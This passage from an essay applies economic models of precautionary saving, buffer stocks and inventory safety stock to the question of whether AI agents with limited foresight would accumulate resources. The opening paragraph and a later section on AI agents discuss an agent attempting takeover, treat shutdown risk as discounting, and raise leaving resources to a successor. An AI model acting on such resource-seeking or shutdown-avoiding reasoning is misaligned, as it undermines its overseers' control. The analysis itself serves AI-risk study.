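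If an AI agent made the same mistake as the inexperienced investors, its limits would lead it to seize resources sooner than a perfect planner would. This would fit the conclusion that limited agents seek more resources, but it would contradict premise 3 of the argument, because the agent would give too little weight to flexibility. The investors overcame the mistake by playing dozens of rounds in which investing early cost them a little money. An agent that attempts a takeover and fails may not get another chance, so it would have to learn to wait from safer decisions, such as when to stop testing a program and release it.

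## Precautionary saving and why its targets can stay finite

An agent that postpones an irreversible step hopes to learn something before it acts. A saver may instead hold back in case income falls. For example, a freelance translator may spend less in a good month because next month's orders could be few.

Whether an uncertain income leads an agent to save more depends on its prudence, not on its risk aversion. Suppose an agent earns 100 this year and will earn either 50 or 150 next year, with equal chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, let it save or borrow without interest and give both years equal weight. If it saves *s*, the best choice of *s* satisfies

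*u*′(100 − *s*) = ½*u*′(50 + *s*) + ½*u*′(150 + *s*),

where *u*′ is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption.

With logarithmic utility (ρ = 1), marginal utility is 1/*c*. If the agent saves nothing, an extra unit is worth 0.010 this year and 0.013 on average next year, because it would be worth 0.020 if income turned out to be 50. The agent therefore saves until the two values are equal, at *s* = 11.2. An agent with ρ = 2 saves 14.8. Neither agent would save if next year's income were certain to be 100.

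An agent with the quadratic utility function *u*(*c*) = 400*c* − *c*² is about as risk-averse as the logarithmic agent. It would swap next year's gamble for a sure 88, compared with 87 for the logarithmic agent. But its marginal utility, 400 − 2*c*, falls linearly with consumption. An extra unit is worth 200 this year and either 300 or 100 next year, which averages 200, so the agent saves nothing extra because of the risk, even though it dislikes it.

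Leland (1968) and Sandmo (1970) traced the difference to the shape of marginal utility, which must be convex for income risk to raise saving. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, described prudence as "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself in the face of uncertainty", and measured its strength by −*u*‴/*u*″. For a small risk, the extra wealth needed to restore the agent's spending to its level without the risk is roughly half this measure times the variance of income. For the logarithmic agent, this comes to 1 if next year's income is 90 or 110, and to 4 if it is 80 or 120. A forecaster whose errors are twice as large therefore needs about four times as much extra wealth, provided it knows how large its errors are.

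*Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?* (Janiak and Rojas King, 2024) shows that prudence does not guarantee extra saving when prices, rather than income, are uncertain. With logarithmic utility, a change in prices adds or subtracts the same amount of utility however much the agent has saved, so it does not affect how much the agent chooses to save. An agent that knows its future income but not what that income will buy may therefore have no reason to save more.

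### Saving without prudence

An agent that cannot borrow may save as a precaution even if it is not prudent, as Carroll and Kimball (2001) show in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving*. Suppose the quadratic agent lives for a third year, in which it is certain to earn 100. If it can borrow, it still saves nothing in the first year, because it can spread the loss from a bad second year over the third. If it cannot borrow, the whole loss falls on the second year, so the agent saves 7.1 in the first year to cover part of it.

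A further risk or borrowing limit does not always increase precautionary saving. In Carroll and Kimball's example, a retired person cannot borrow against a public pension. If they also face the risk of large nursing bills, they may save so much for the bills that the borrowing limit no longer matters. Bounded agents often have several limits at once, so adding up the separate effects of each limit on saving would be a mistake.

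### The buffer-stock model

These examples cover only two or three years, so they cannot show whether saving ever stops. Deaton (1991), in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, studied impatient consumers who cannot borrow and found that they use their assets as a buffer against bad years. Christopher Carroll then showed that similar behaviour can arise without a borrowing limit. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, give the conditions for this.

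Let *m* be everything the agent has in hand, including this year's income, divided by its normal yearly income. Let *c* be its consumption on the same scale. Next year it will have

*m*′ = (*R*/(*G*ψ)) × (*m* − *c*) + ξ.

Here *R* is one plus the interest rate and *G* is the factor by which normal income grows in an average year. The random term ψ is a lasting change in normal income, such as a promotion, and ξ is a temporary one, such as a month off sick. Both are 1 on average. The formula divides savings by *G*ψ to express them relative to the new normal income.

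For example, someone with a normal income of £20,000 and £30,000 in hand has *m* = 1.5. Suppose the interest rate is 4 per cent, income grows by 3 per cent, and there are no lasting shocks. If this person spends about £20,100, *m* will again be 1.5 next year on average. If they spend more, *m* will tend to fall.

Impatience makes the agent want to spend what it has, while precaution makes it want to hold something back. Precaution weakens as *m* rises, because a bad year does less harm to an agent with plenty in reserve. The target is the level of *m* at which the two motives balance, so that the average *m*′ equals *m*. An agent below its target tends to build up its resources, and one above it tends to run them down.

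In their main numerical example, Carroll and Shanker assume an interest rate of 4 per cent, income growth of 3 per cent, β = 0.96 and ρ = 2. Lasting and temporary income shocks each have a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, and consumers receive no income in one year out of 200. The target, which includes the current year's income, is between 1.1 and 1.9 times normal income. With similar assumptions, simulated consumers in Carroll (2001), *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints*, hold average savings of 0.43 years' income, or about five months' worth.

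Being able to borrow reduces the need for savings almost one for one. In a version of Carroll's simulation in which income never falls below half its normal level, consumers who cannot borrow hold 0.28 years' income on average. If they can borrow up to 0.3 years' income, the average falls to −0.03. The distance between their current position and the lowest one they could reach protects them, and a credit line can provide that distance as well as savings can.

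The model also shows how an agent's planning horizon affects its saving. Economists have no formula for the best level of spending, so they compute it backwards from the last year of life. In that year the agent spends everything, and in the year before it holds a little back. By about ten years from the end, the spending rule is almost the same from one year to the next. An agent that considers only the current year therefore saves nothing, while one that plans ten years ahead saves nearly as much as one that plans for ever.

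### When a target exists

The main condition is growth impatience:

(*R*β)^(1/ρ)/*G* < 1.

The numerator is the factor by which the agent would want its consumption to grow each year if there were no uncertainty. If its income grows faster than this, the agent wants to spend some of its future income now and runs down its savings unless precaution stops it.

For an individual agent to have a target, Carroll and Shanker use a stronger condition, which multiplies the same ratio by the average of 1/ψ, about 1.01 in their example. The table gives both numbers for four agents with *R* = 1.04 and ρ = 2.

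| β | *G* | Growth impatience (below 1 if met) | Stronger condition (below 1 if met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.009 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.010 | 1.020 |

The first agent meets both conditions, the third barely meets the weaker one, and the last meets neither. Carroll simulated the third agent's case without lasting shocks, which makes the two conditions identical. Average savings were 2.26 years' income, five times as much as with 3 per cent growth.

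Growth impatience alone is enough for a whole population to have a stable ratio of resources to income, even if individual agents have no targets. An agent may have no target because its own ratio, *m*, can rise without any saving. Suppose an agent has savings of 1,000, or 10 years' income, and its income changes from 100 to either 80 or 120 with equal probability. Its savings are then worth 12.5 or 8.3 years' income, which averages 10.4. Agents whose ratios rise in this way have low incomes, so they count for less in the population's total.

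When Carroll and Shanker quadruple the variance of the lasting shocks in their example, the individual target disappears. They warn that the extra risk has not made the agent more patient. Precaution can explain why an agent with little wants more. But precaution against income risk is negligible when an agent's savings are large compared with its income, so it has trouble explaining why such an agent would still want more.

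These conditions are sufficient for a target to exist, so we would need a separate argument to show that the last agent in the table would accumulate without limit.

### How much additional risk raises the target

Even a remote possibility of a year without income has a large effect on saving. If ρ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the agent never spends everything it has and never borrows, even if lenders would let it. It always keeps at least a share (*p*β*R*)^(1/ρ)/*R* of what it has in hand, where *p* is the probability of a year without income. With Carroll and Shanker's numbers, this minimum is 7 per cent. With ρ = 2, making such a year a hundred times less likely only cuts the minimum to a tenth of its former size.

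Carroll and Jeanne (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Precautionary Reserves, Net Foreign Assets, or Sovereign Wealth Funds*, derive an exact formula for the target in a simpler model. Workers face a constant yearly risk *p* of losing their job for good, after which they live on their savings. The target ratio of wealth to yearly income is

1/[*G*/*R* − 1 + κ(1 + (*g*^(−ρ) − 1)/*p*)^(1/ρ)],

where *g* is the growth impatience ratio and κ is the share of their wealth that people without a job spend each year.

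In the main example, *R* is 1.04, β is 1/1.04, ρ is 2, workers' income grows by about 5 per cent a year, and workers live for another 20 years on average after losing their job. The target is 4.85 years' income, far more than in the earlier simulations, because workers who lose their job never work again. The next table applies the formula to other levels of risk, and to a worker who does not discount the future.

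| Yearly risk of losing all income for good | Target with β = 0.96 | Target with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2.5% | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 8.9 | 11.6 |

A higher risk of losing the job always raises the target, but by less and less. Raising the risk from 2.5 per cent to 25 per cent less than doubles the target. Part of that increase isn't precautionary, because a higher risk also lowers the income a worker can expect.

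As the risk approaches zero, so does the target. But if the risk is exactly zero, the model predicts that consumers with a secure income growing by 3 per cent a year would borrow against it until their country's foreign debts were close to 70 times its yearly output. An agent that overlooks a remote disaster can therefore behave very differently from one that allows for it, even if the second agent estimates the probability poorly. Whether the agent knows that it could be wrong matters most, as it did for the traveller who felt sure the meeting would end on time.

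### Agents that are too patient to stop

Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, study a consumer who lives forever and has an uncertain income. If the consumer plans optimally, an extra unit of wealth today is worth at least β*R* times the expected value of an extra unit next year, because otherwise the consumer should save more.

The last agent in the table of conditions has β = 0.98, no income growth and a β*R* of 1.019. The average value of an extra unit must then fall by at least about 2 per cent a year, to at most 15 per cent of its starting value after a century. It can approach zero only if consumption grows without limit. If income has a ceiling, savings must also grow without limit to pay for that consumption.

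This result does not depend on uncertainty, since a consumer with β*R* above 1 accumulates without limit even if it knows exactly what it will earn. *Household Saving in LDCs* makes the related point that impatient people most need a buffer. People who are patient, or who earn a good return, build up assets anyway, so a temporary fall in income seldom troubles them.

Uncertainty determines whether consumption stays finite only when β*R* is exactly 1. Chamberlain and Wilson prove that consumption then normally settles at a finite level if income is known, but grows without limit if income is random enough. If consumption settled while income remained unpredictable, the agent's savings would eventually either run out or grow far beyond what it needed to keep consuming at that level, and neither fits a good plan. Chamberlain and Wilson caution that risk aversion alone does not explain the result.

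If β*R* is below 1, savings usually stay finite. But Chamberlain and Wilson cite an example by Schechtman and Escudero in which an impatient consumer saves without limit because of an unusual utility function. With Carroll and Shanker's utility functions and no income growth or lasting shocks, β*R* below 1 is the same as growth impatience, so a target exists.

A finite target limits an agent's reserve only relative to its income. The second agent in the table of conditions, with β = 0.98 and 3 per cent growth, has a β*R* above 1, so its consumption grows without limit. It still has a finite target because the target is a ratio to income, and its income keeps growing too. An agent that finds a way to double its normal income also doubles the reserve it wants.

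### What could take the place of consumption and impatience in an AI agent

Consumption means using up resources to achieve the agent's ultimate goal. An AI system that looks for new drugs could consume money or computing power by running experiments, and save by keeping them for later experiments. Some goals give an agent no reason to consume along the way. For example, a trading system whose goal is to have as much money as possible on 31 December has no reason to use any up before then, however well or badly it forecasts.

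An AI agent might not be prudent. If it wants as many paperclips as possible and each takes the same resources to make, its utility is linear in resources (ρ = 0) and income risk alone gives it no reason to save. But if each doubling of its computing power is worth the same to it, its utility is logarithmic and it is prudent.

As with the decision when to seize resources, a constant risk of being shut down works like a lower β, which is how Carroll and Shanker treat the risk of death. An agent with β = 0.999, an interest rate of 4 per cent and a steady income is too patient to have a target, but a yearly shutdown risk of 4 per cent is enough to give it one. This assumes that the agent cares only about what it does with the resources itself. If it wants its goal achieved after it is gone, it also has a reason to leave resources to a successor that shares the goal.

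An agent is satiated when more resources are of no use to it. A system whose only goal is to book a flight has no use for spare computing power once the flight is booked. An agent whose goal has diminishing returns is not satiated, because more resources still help. Chamberlain and Wilson's consumer has a utility function with an upper limit, but more consumption always brings its utility a little closer to that limit, so a patient consumer never stops accumulating. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips is in a similar position if each extra check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded.

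For an agent that does not discount, growth impatience requires *G* to be greater than *R*^(1/ρ). With ρ = 2 and a return of 4 per cent, its income must grow by more than 2 per cent a year. If it can earn 20 per cent on its resources, for instance by investing in a profitable business, the threshold is 9.5 per cent. High returns can outweigh considerable impatience, since an agent with β = 0.9 and a return of 20 per cent has a β*R* of 1.08.

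Cognitive limits can also make an agent accumulate less. Earning a high return takes skill, and an agent that forecasts markets badly may earn nothing on what it saves. Its *R* is then 1, so even with β = 0.999 and a steady income it meets the condition for a finite target. A skilled investor with the same preferences and income would go on accumulating.

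## How much people with limited foresight save

Households have to decide how much to save without the computers that economists use to find the best saving rule. They may misjudge a risk, lose track of their money, expect to misspend what they save, or keep to a habit they never reconsider. Some of these limits lead people to save too little and others too much. The direction often depends on whether people know they have the limit.

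### Misjudging how large a risk is

In the earlier two-year example, an agent with logarithmic utility earned 100 in the first year and either 50 or 150 in the second. It knew how large the risk was and saved about 11 because of it. The table illustrates how much the agent would save if it had a different impression of next year's income.

| What the agent expects to earn next year | Precautionary saving |
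|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 0 |
| 75 or 125 | 3 |
| 50 or 150 (correct) | 11 |
| 25 or 175 | 23 |

An agent that perceives only half of the risk saves about a quarter as much as one that perceives all of it. A poor forecaster can also overestimate the risk and save twice as much as it needs. If half the people in a group expected 75 or 125 and the other half expected 25 or 175, they would save 13 on average, slightly more than a group in which everyone judged the risk correctly.

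Gabaix (2023), in *Behavioral Macroeconomics Via Sparse Dynamic Programming*, models agents that tend to perceive too little risk. A "sparse" agent starts by assuming that its income and the interest rate never change. It adds a complication only if this would change its decision enough to be worth the effort of thinking about it. In one calibration, an agent that disregards anything that would change its spending by less than 2 per cent completely ignores changes in the interest rate. It still takes account of changes in its income until that threshold reaches about 10 per cent.

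Gabaix concludes that sparse agents save too little because they partly ignore income risk. They are likely to be worst prepared for modest risks. In the two-year example, an agent whose income could be 80 or 120 should save only 2, so one with a threshold of 5 per cent would ignore the risk. The same agent would notice the risk if its income could be 50 or 150, when it should save 11.

Gabaix also applies the model to retirement. An agent earns 100 a year for 40 years and then 80 a year for 20 years, with no interest. A fully rational agent spends about 93 every year and retires with savings of 267. A moderately sparse agent doesn't think about retirement for the first 20 years, because the loss of income is too far away. It then saves a little, and more as retirement approaches. According to Gabaix's formulas, it retires with savings of 100 and cuts its spending from 90 to 85. A very sparse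 agent saves nothing.

The sparse agent saves too little here because it overlooks a loss. If its income were going to rise to 120 instead, a rational agent would borrow to spend about 107 a year from the start. A very sparse agent would spend only 100 and so save more than the rational one. Limited foresight reduces saving only when the future is worse than the agent assumes.

### Losing track of one's own money

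In theories of rational inattention, which grew out of work by the economist Christopher Sims, people know how best to respond to their circumstances but do not track them closely, because doing so takes effort. For example, someone may know how much to spend if they have £5,000 in the bank but not know whether they have £5,000.

A saver who knows this about themselves has a reason to save as a precaution even if their income is certain. Suppose an agent earns 100 in both years of the example, but its savings account may hold 20 more or 20 less than the agent thinks, and it won't find out which until next year. With logarithmic utility, it should save 2 this year in case the balance is low, while an agent that trusts its estimate would save nothing. If the estimate could be off by 50, the agent should save 11, the same as if its income were uncertain by that amount.

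The usual result in this literature, however, is that inattentive consumers change their spending too little when their circumstances change, as Ilut and Valchev note in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*. A household that hasn't noticed a pay rise saves the extra money by default, while one that hasn't noticed a pay cut runs down its savings. If people instead decide how much to save and spend whatever remains, their spending changes too much and their savings too little. Inattention can therefore raise or lower saving.

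### Expecting to spend savings badly

In Gabaix's model, an agent that foresees its own inattention behaves almost the same as one that does not, as long as what it overlooks is small. When the mistakes are larger, a saver who foresees them has more reason to act differently now. Lian (2023), in *Mistakes in Future Consumption, High MPCs Now*, studies people who expect to misspend their savings later, whatever the reason.

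Suppose an agent receives a windfall of 300, has no other money and wants to spread it over three years. Without mistakes, it would spend 100 a year. But suppose it expects that in the second year it will spend the wrong share of what is left. Let λ measure the mistake, so that the agent spends (1 − λ)/2 of the remaining money in the second year instead of half. If the agent allows for this, it should spend the following share of the windfall in the first year:

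(1 + λ²)/(3 + λ²).

At λ = 0 the agent spends one-third of the money at once. At λ = ½ it spends 115, and at λ = 1, when it expects to leave the rest untouched until the third year, it spends 150. Because the formula contains the square of λ, an agent that expects to overspend next year reacts the same way as one that expects to underspend. Either way, it will get less benefit from the money it saves.

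The same formula applies to losses, so it does not imply that limited agents save less in general. An agent that loses 300 cuts its spending this year by 115 or 150, where an agent without mistakes would cut it by 100. An agent that expects to handle savings badly therefore saves less of a gain and draws less on its savings after a loss. In a version of Lian's model with an infinite horizon, large enough mistakes lead the agent to spend all of any windfall immediately.

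Lian also considers a mistake that does not depend on how much the agent has saved, such as always spending 30 too much in the second year. A prudent agent that expects this kind of mistake saves more, at least if the mistake is small. With logarithmic utility and 300 to spend over three years, an agent that expects to spend 30 too much in the second year and 30 less in the third to make up for it should spend 94 in the first year instead of 100. In this case a cognitive limit does make an agent want a larger reserve, as the claim about limited agents implies, provided the agent knows about the limit.

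One common reason to expect mistakes is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to today over every later time. A present-biased person who plans to start saving next year will want to postpone it again when next year comes. Lian cites an estimate by Hunt Allcott and colleagues that people foresee most of their own present bias. Someone who foresees it may put their savings into assets that are costly to withdraw. They save more but choose fewer options, whereas the argument about limited agents predicts they will want both reserves and flexibility.

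### Habits that people stop reconsidering

In Ilut and Valchev's own model, people know exactly what they have but find it hard to work out what to do with it. Thinking gives them a rough idea of the best amount to spend, and they remember what they concluded in earlier situations. They rely on those conclusions when a new situation resembles one they have thought about before, and think again only if the situation is unfamiliar enough to make them doubt their first answer.

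This can produce lasting mistakes even if people's initial ideas are right on average. Suppose a household believes that, however much wealth it has, it should spend more than the amount that would keep that wealth constant. It will run down its savings until none are left. From then on it spends its income every year, and nothing unfamiliar happens to make it reconsider. Ilut and Valchev call this a learning trap.

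Households can also get stuck at a positive level of savings. If a household whose wealth is above a certain level spends more than would keep its wealth constant, and spends less than that when its wealth is below the level, its wealth keeps returning there. This level resembles the target in a buffer-stock model, but it depends on what the household happened to conclude when it last thought about how much to spend, so two households with the same income, risks and preferences can settle on very different reserves.

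Ilut and Valchev simulate an economy of such households and compare it with one in which everyone knows the best rule. About 71 per cent of the limited households are in a learning trap at any time, and a trapped household has only a 0.8 per cent chance of leaving in the next period.

| | Households that know the best rule | Households that must work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Share with savings below two months' income | 0.7% | 22% |
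| Interest rate | 4.15% | 3.89% |
| Inequality of wealth (Gini coefficient, from 0 for equality to 1) | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The lower interest rate reflects more total saving and, under the model's production function, corresponds to a capital stock about 3 per cent larger. A limit on thinking therefore leaves a fifth of households with almost no reserve but slightly raises total saving, because some of the other households settle on large reserves. A researcher might conclude that limited agents are more cautious after looking only at average wealth, or less cautious after looking only at the typical poor household.

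Ilut and Valchev's households are naive and try to work out what a perfect planner would do. Some accumulate more than that planner would because they reach the wrong conclusion about how much to spend. This fits the claim that limited agents seek more resources, at least on average, but it doesn't support the reasoning behind the claim, because the households aren't saving more in response to their limits.

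### How long it takes to learn a good rule

Savers who can't calculate the best rule might discover a good one by trying several and keeping the best. Yildizoglu, Senegas and colleagues (2014) set out to challenge an earlier simulation which suggested that learning this way takes far too long. In that simulation, a consumer has an average income of 1 a year, but earns only 0.7 in one year out of five and 1.3 in another. The consumer cannot borrow and considers 400 rules, each of which combines a target level of resources with how quickly to return to it.

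The best of these simple rules are very good. A consumer who knew the perfect rule would pay only about 0.3 per cent of one year's income to avoid switching permanently to the best simple rule, but more than half a year's income to avoid the rule of spending everything at once.

Good rules are hard to tell from bad ones because a few lucky years can make a reckless rule look wise. A rule counts as good here if the consumer would pay less than 5 per cent of a year's income to avoid it. A consumer without savings who tries each rule once for 50 years needs 20,000 years and finds a good rule only 24 per cent of the time. Trying each rule 200 times raises the success rate to 86 per cent but takes 4 million years. A more efficient search that compared only four rules would still take about 10,000 years.

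Yildizoglu and colleagues found that agents in their own simulations also failed to learn satisfactory behaviour by adapting to experience or imitating one another. Agents did better when they could form expectations from a mental model that they kept revising. Agents therefore seem to need some foresight to learn how to save, and without it they may not find a good rule even with plenty of experience.

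This obstacle is smaller for an AI agent that learns in simulation, since a computer can run millions of simulated years. But the agent would learn a rule that works well in the simulated world, and the world where it later acts may have different risks.

### Saving in the laboratory

Experimenters can speed up learning by having people live through many short lives. They can also set the income, risk and discounting that everyone faces, which researchers studying real households cannot do. In *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings*, Duffy and Orland gave 150 students in California 30 lives of three periods each. The students received a random income in each period and decided how much to spend in the first two, and the computer spent whatever they had left in the third. Spending earned them real money according to a logarithmic utility function, so they did best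 by spreading it evenly. There was no interest and no discounting.

Income ranged from 35 to 105 in each period for 100 of the students and from 60 to 80 for the other 50, with an average of 70 in both groups. The students with the riskier income saved about 7 more in the first period than the others, whereas the best strategy, according to the savings functions that Duffy and Orland report, was to save about 4 more.

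This is the clearest evidence in the study that people save more when they face more risk, but part of the extra saving may come from mistakes. Students could borrow only as much as they could repay from the lowest possible income. Those with the riskier income could therefore borrow less, so someone choosing at random from the permitted amounts would have saved 12.5 more with that income. The students' decisions were generally closer to the best strategy than to random choice, but even a little randomness could explain why they responded to risk more strongly than the theory predicts.

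In half of their lives, the students knew that they would be unable to borrow in the second period, which should have led them to save more in the first. Instead they saved slightly less, although the difference was not significant. Duffy and Orland warn that they would have needed many more participants to detect an effect of the predicted size.

A dislike of debt could also explain why the borrowing limit had no visible effect, since people who avoid borrowing have little reason to prepare for a time when they can't borrow. In the first period, students borrowed in only 52 to 60 per cent of the cases where borrowing was the best choice, depending on the treatment, but saved in 69 to 81 per cent of the cases where saving was best. In the second period, students in every treatment saved more than was optimal, even allowing for their first-period choices.

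Duffy and Orland also tested how the students think with four questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Each additional correct answer was associated with first-period decisions about 3.5 closer to the best amount. Students with low scores missed the best amount by more, whether they saved too much or too little. Scores had no clear relationship with how much students saved overall.

In this experiment, students with weaker reasoning made larger errors in both directions, saving too much and saving too little. This counts against both the simple view that cognitive limits make people hoard and the simple view that they make people careless. The test is only one measure of ability, and the students may have differed in other ways. Their grades and their performance on a puzzle that required planning several moves ahead did not predict their errors, but almost everyone solved the puzzle,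 so it could hardly have separated good planners from bad ones.

Practice reduced the students' errors by 13 to 26 per cent over 15 lives. Duffy and Orland report that earlier experiments by Ballinger and colleagues (2003) and Brown and colleagues (2009) also found that people save better with repetition. The students lost little through these errors, because their first-period choices still earned between 95 and 99 per cent of the maximum. People who save too little in real life may lose far more, but they can't practise over repeated lives.

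### Why many households have small reserves

About 23 per cent of American households have less than two months' income in savings, according to research by Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils and Corina Boar. Ilut and Valchev try to explain this finding. Low savings alone are not enough to conclude that limited foresight weakens precaution. A household may have little saved because it is impatient or present-biased, has had bad luck, has an income that barely covers its basic needs, or expects the state to help in an emergency.

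It is hard to tell from the size of an agent's reserve whether the agent is impatient or inattentive. The next table illustrates this with four agents in the two-year example. The patient agents give both years equal weight, while the impatient ones give next year a weight of 0.7. A negative number means the agent borrows.

| Agent | Saving if next year's income is certain to be 100 | Saving if it is 50 or 150 | Effect of the risk |
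|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, attentive to risk | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Patient, ignores risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impatient, attentive to risk | −18 | −3 | 15 |
| Impatient, ignores risk | −18 | −18 | 0 |

The impatient agent that considers risk changes its behaviour in response to risk more than any other agent does, yet it ends up in debt, with less money than the patient agent that ignores risk. So low savings are poor evidence of weak precaution. A better test is whether people save more when their risk increases, as in Duffy and Orland's experiment. But this test cannot distinguish present bias from ordinary impatience, because the two have the same effect when there are only two periods.

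The same test is difficult to run on real households because people partly choose the risks they face. Duffy and Orland give the example of German civil servants, who have very secure incomes. If cautious people are drawn to secure jobs and also save a lot, comparing secure and insecure workers will understate how much people save as a precaution. Results from household studies differ accordingly. Duffy and Orland cite Carroll and colleagues, who found that saving is closely associated with expectations of unemployment, and Scott Fulford, who found that income uncertainty has no effect on savings that people can easily spend. Fulford suggests that households save for unexpected expenses instead.

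Aguiar, Bils and Boar separated bad luck from more lasting causes of low savings. A household that has had bad luck should hold back its spending for a while to rebuild its savings, then spend more. In Ilut and Valchev's simulation of perfect planners, households with low savings increase their spending over the next two years by 1.5 percentage points more than others do. In the American data, the difference was only 0.2 points overall, but it ranged from 2.3 points for households that rarely had low savings to about −1.4 points for those that always did.

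Some households with small reserves therefore seem to be rebuilding them, while others are keeping theirs small. The data do not show why the second group has such a low target. Impatient households would behave this way, and so would households in a learning trap. Ilut and Valchev's simulated households are all equally patient and still behave much like the real ones, which shows that the effort of thinking could explain the pattern but not that it does. However, they set how difficult thinking is in the model to match how much wealthy households spend out of extra income, not to fit the number of households with low savings.

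Stronger evidence of limited foresight comes from predictable losses of income. When American workers' unemployment benefits run out, on a date they could have known in advance, their spending falls by about 11 per cent. In Ilut and Valchev's model, perfect planners hardly cut their spending, while households with limited foresight cut it by 10 per cent because they don't reconsider their habits until their income has fallen. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the drop, because the loss is predictable, but present bias might, since people may see a loss coming and still put off preparing for it.

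Gabaix points to a similar fall in spending at retirement. This is weaker evidence, because retired people no longer have work expenses and have more time to look for bargains, so they can live as well on less. Survey answers about planning fit the idea that people think about retirement late. In work by Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell that Gabaix cites, 23 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 had worked out how much they needed to save for retirement, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 45 to 59. But a slow thinker can have good reason to postpone the calculation until they know more about their career and health, and these figures do not show that planning makes people wealthier.

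Some people also save without meaning to. About 80 per cent of American taxpayers overpay their tax during the year and get a refund, which averaged about $2,800 in 2020. Duffy and Orland mention this as evidence that even people with little money can save more than seems sensible, since the overpayment is an interest-free loan to the government. But it hardly shows precaution, because taxpayers can't use the money in an emergency that comes before the refund.

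A more direct approach is to ask people how large a reserve they want. *A Direct Test of the Buffer-Stock Model of Saving* (Jappelli, Padula and Pistaferri, 2007) used answers from Italian surveys in 2002 and 2004 about how much a family needed in savings for unexpected events, such as illness or a loss of earnings. The median answer was €25,000. Answers to a similar question in the United States mostly lay between $5,000 and $10,000.

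In simulations of the buffer-stock model, households spend roughly 50 to 60 cents of each additional euro that puts them above their savings target. Jappelli and colleagues found that Italian households did not behave this way, even in the groups most likely to do so.

In the buffer-stock model, impatience keeps young people's wealth from growing faster than their income. Jappelli and colleagues found that young Italians' saving fitted models with less impatience, in which people build up wealth for retirement from an early age. Such households keep saving after they reach their emergency target because they are looking several decades ahead. The result therefore does not mean that Italians took too few precautions.

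## Stocks and slack in organisations that cannot forecast well

Organisations can often choose between forecasting better and holding larger reserves, whereas a household can do little to improve a bad forecast of its income. A company can hire analysts, buy sales data or ask its customers to order earlier, or it can spend the same money on more stock.

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Herbert Simon worked out how far reserves can replace foresight. His example is an imaginary animal looking for food, but Franks (1994) explains in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies* that Simon meant it to show that all economic organisations have limited rationality.

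### Storage in place of foresight

The animal lives on a network of paths. A small share *p* of the points where paths meet have one meal each, and *d* paths lead on from each point. The animal can see food up to *v* moves away, and starves if it makes *H* moves without eating. It wanders at random until it sees food, goes there and eats, then rests if it has energy to spare.

Each move brings *dᵛ* new points into view. The animal has to spot food within *H* − *v* moves, because it needs the last *v* moves to reach it. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

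*Q* = (1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*)*dᵛ*).

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, the animal sees three moves ahead, and *H* − *v* is 100. The animal can inspect 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 points before it is too late to reach food, and the chance that none of them has any is about one in 22,000. Raising *H* − *v* by a third, to 133, cuts that risk to about one in 600,000. Seeing one more move ahead cuts it to about one in 10⁴³, because the animal can then inspect about ten times as many points.

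The table uses the same arithmetic to extend Simon's example to animals that see less far. The third column gives the storage that would keep the risk of starving at one in 22,000. The last column gives the best amount of storage if carrying food is a burden and starving is as bad as having to carry it for 5,000 moves.

| Moves it sees ahead, *v* | Chance of starving if *H* − *v* is 100 | *H* − *v* needed for the original safety | Best *H* − *v* if storage has a cost |
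|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10⁴³ | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 in 22,000 | 100 | 62 |
| 2 | 37% | 1,000 | 391 |
| 1 | 90% | 10,000 | 1,609 |
| 0 | 99% | 100,000 | 0 |

In this model, an animal that loses one move of foresight needs ten times as much storage to be as safe as before. This is the strongest support from any model in this literature for the idea that a limited agent needs larger reserves. But the size of the effect depends on the animal's surroundings. If two paths led on from each point, losing a move of foresight would only double the storage needed.

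The last column is less favourable to the idea. As the animal's foresight gets worse, it should at first store more, but an animal that sees nothing beyond its own position should store nothing, because each extra unit of food hardly improves its chances. Similarly, it may be worth someone running a start-up raising enough money for another year of looking for customers if they have some promising leads, but it may be better to close if they have no idea who might buy the product.

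Simon's world is also unusually simple. Franks places it in the first of four types of environment that the organisation theorist Fred Emery described in 1967. Its food is scattered at random and nothing changes, so the animal has nothing to learn. In Emery's second type, resources form patterns, and an organisation can learn where to find them instead of storing more. In the third, the organisation has competitors. In the fourth (a "turbulent field"), the environment itself keeps changing, so stored goods can lose their value, as last year's phones do in a warehouse.

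### How inventory managers set a reserve

Companies that hold goods for sale make Simon's calculation routinely. They keep "safety stock" on top of what they expect to sell before the next delivery. ASCM's *Safety Stock*, a guide from a professional association of supply-chain managers, defines it as inventory that protects against forecast errors and fluctuations in demand or supply. If deliveries always take the same time, the usual rule is

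safety stock = *z* × σ × √*L*,

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily forecast error, *L* is the delivery time in days, and *z* depends on how often the company is willing to run out. The square root appears because errors on different days partly cancel out.

Suppose a shop's forecasts are typically wrong by 20 units a day and deliveries take nine days. To have enough stock 95 per cent of the time, it needs a *z* of 1.645 and a safety stock of 1.645 × 20 × √9, or about 99 units. If its forecast error doubles, it needs 197. If the typical error stays at 20 units but is the same size and in the same direction every day, the errors don't cancel out, and it needs 296.

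The safety stock rule depends on forecast error, not on how much demand varies. Course notes on edX make this point about σ, which textbooks often define as the variability of demand. A bakery that always sells 50 loaves on weekdays and 200 on Saturdays needs no safety stock because it can predict its sales, while one with steadier but less predictable sales needs some. Safety stock is therefore a clear case in which a limit on forecasting, and not just a risky environment, increases the reserve an organisation needs.

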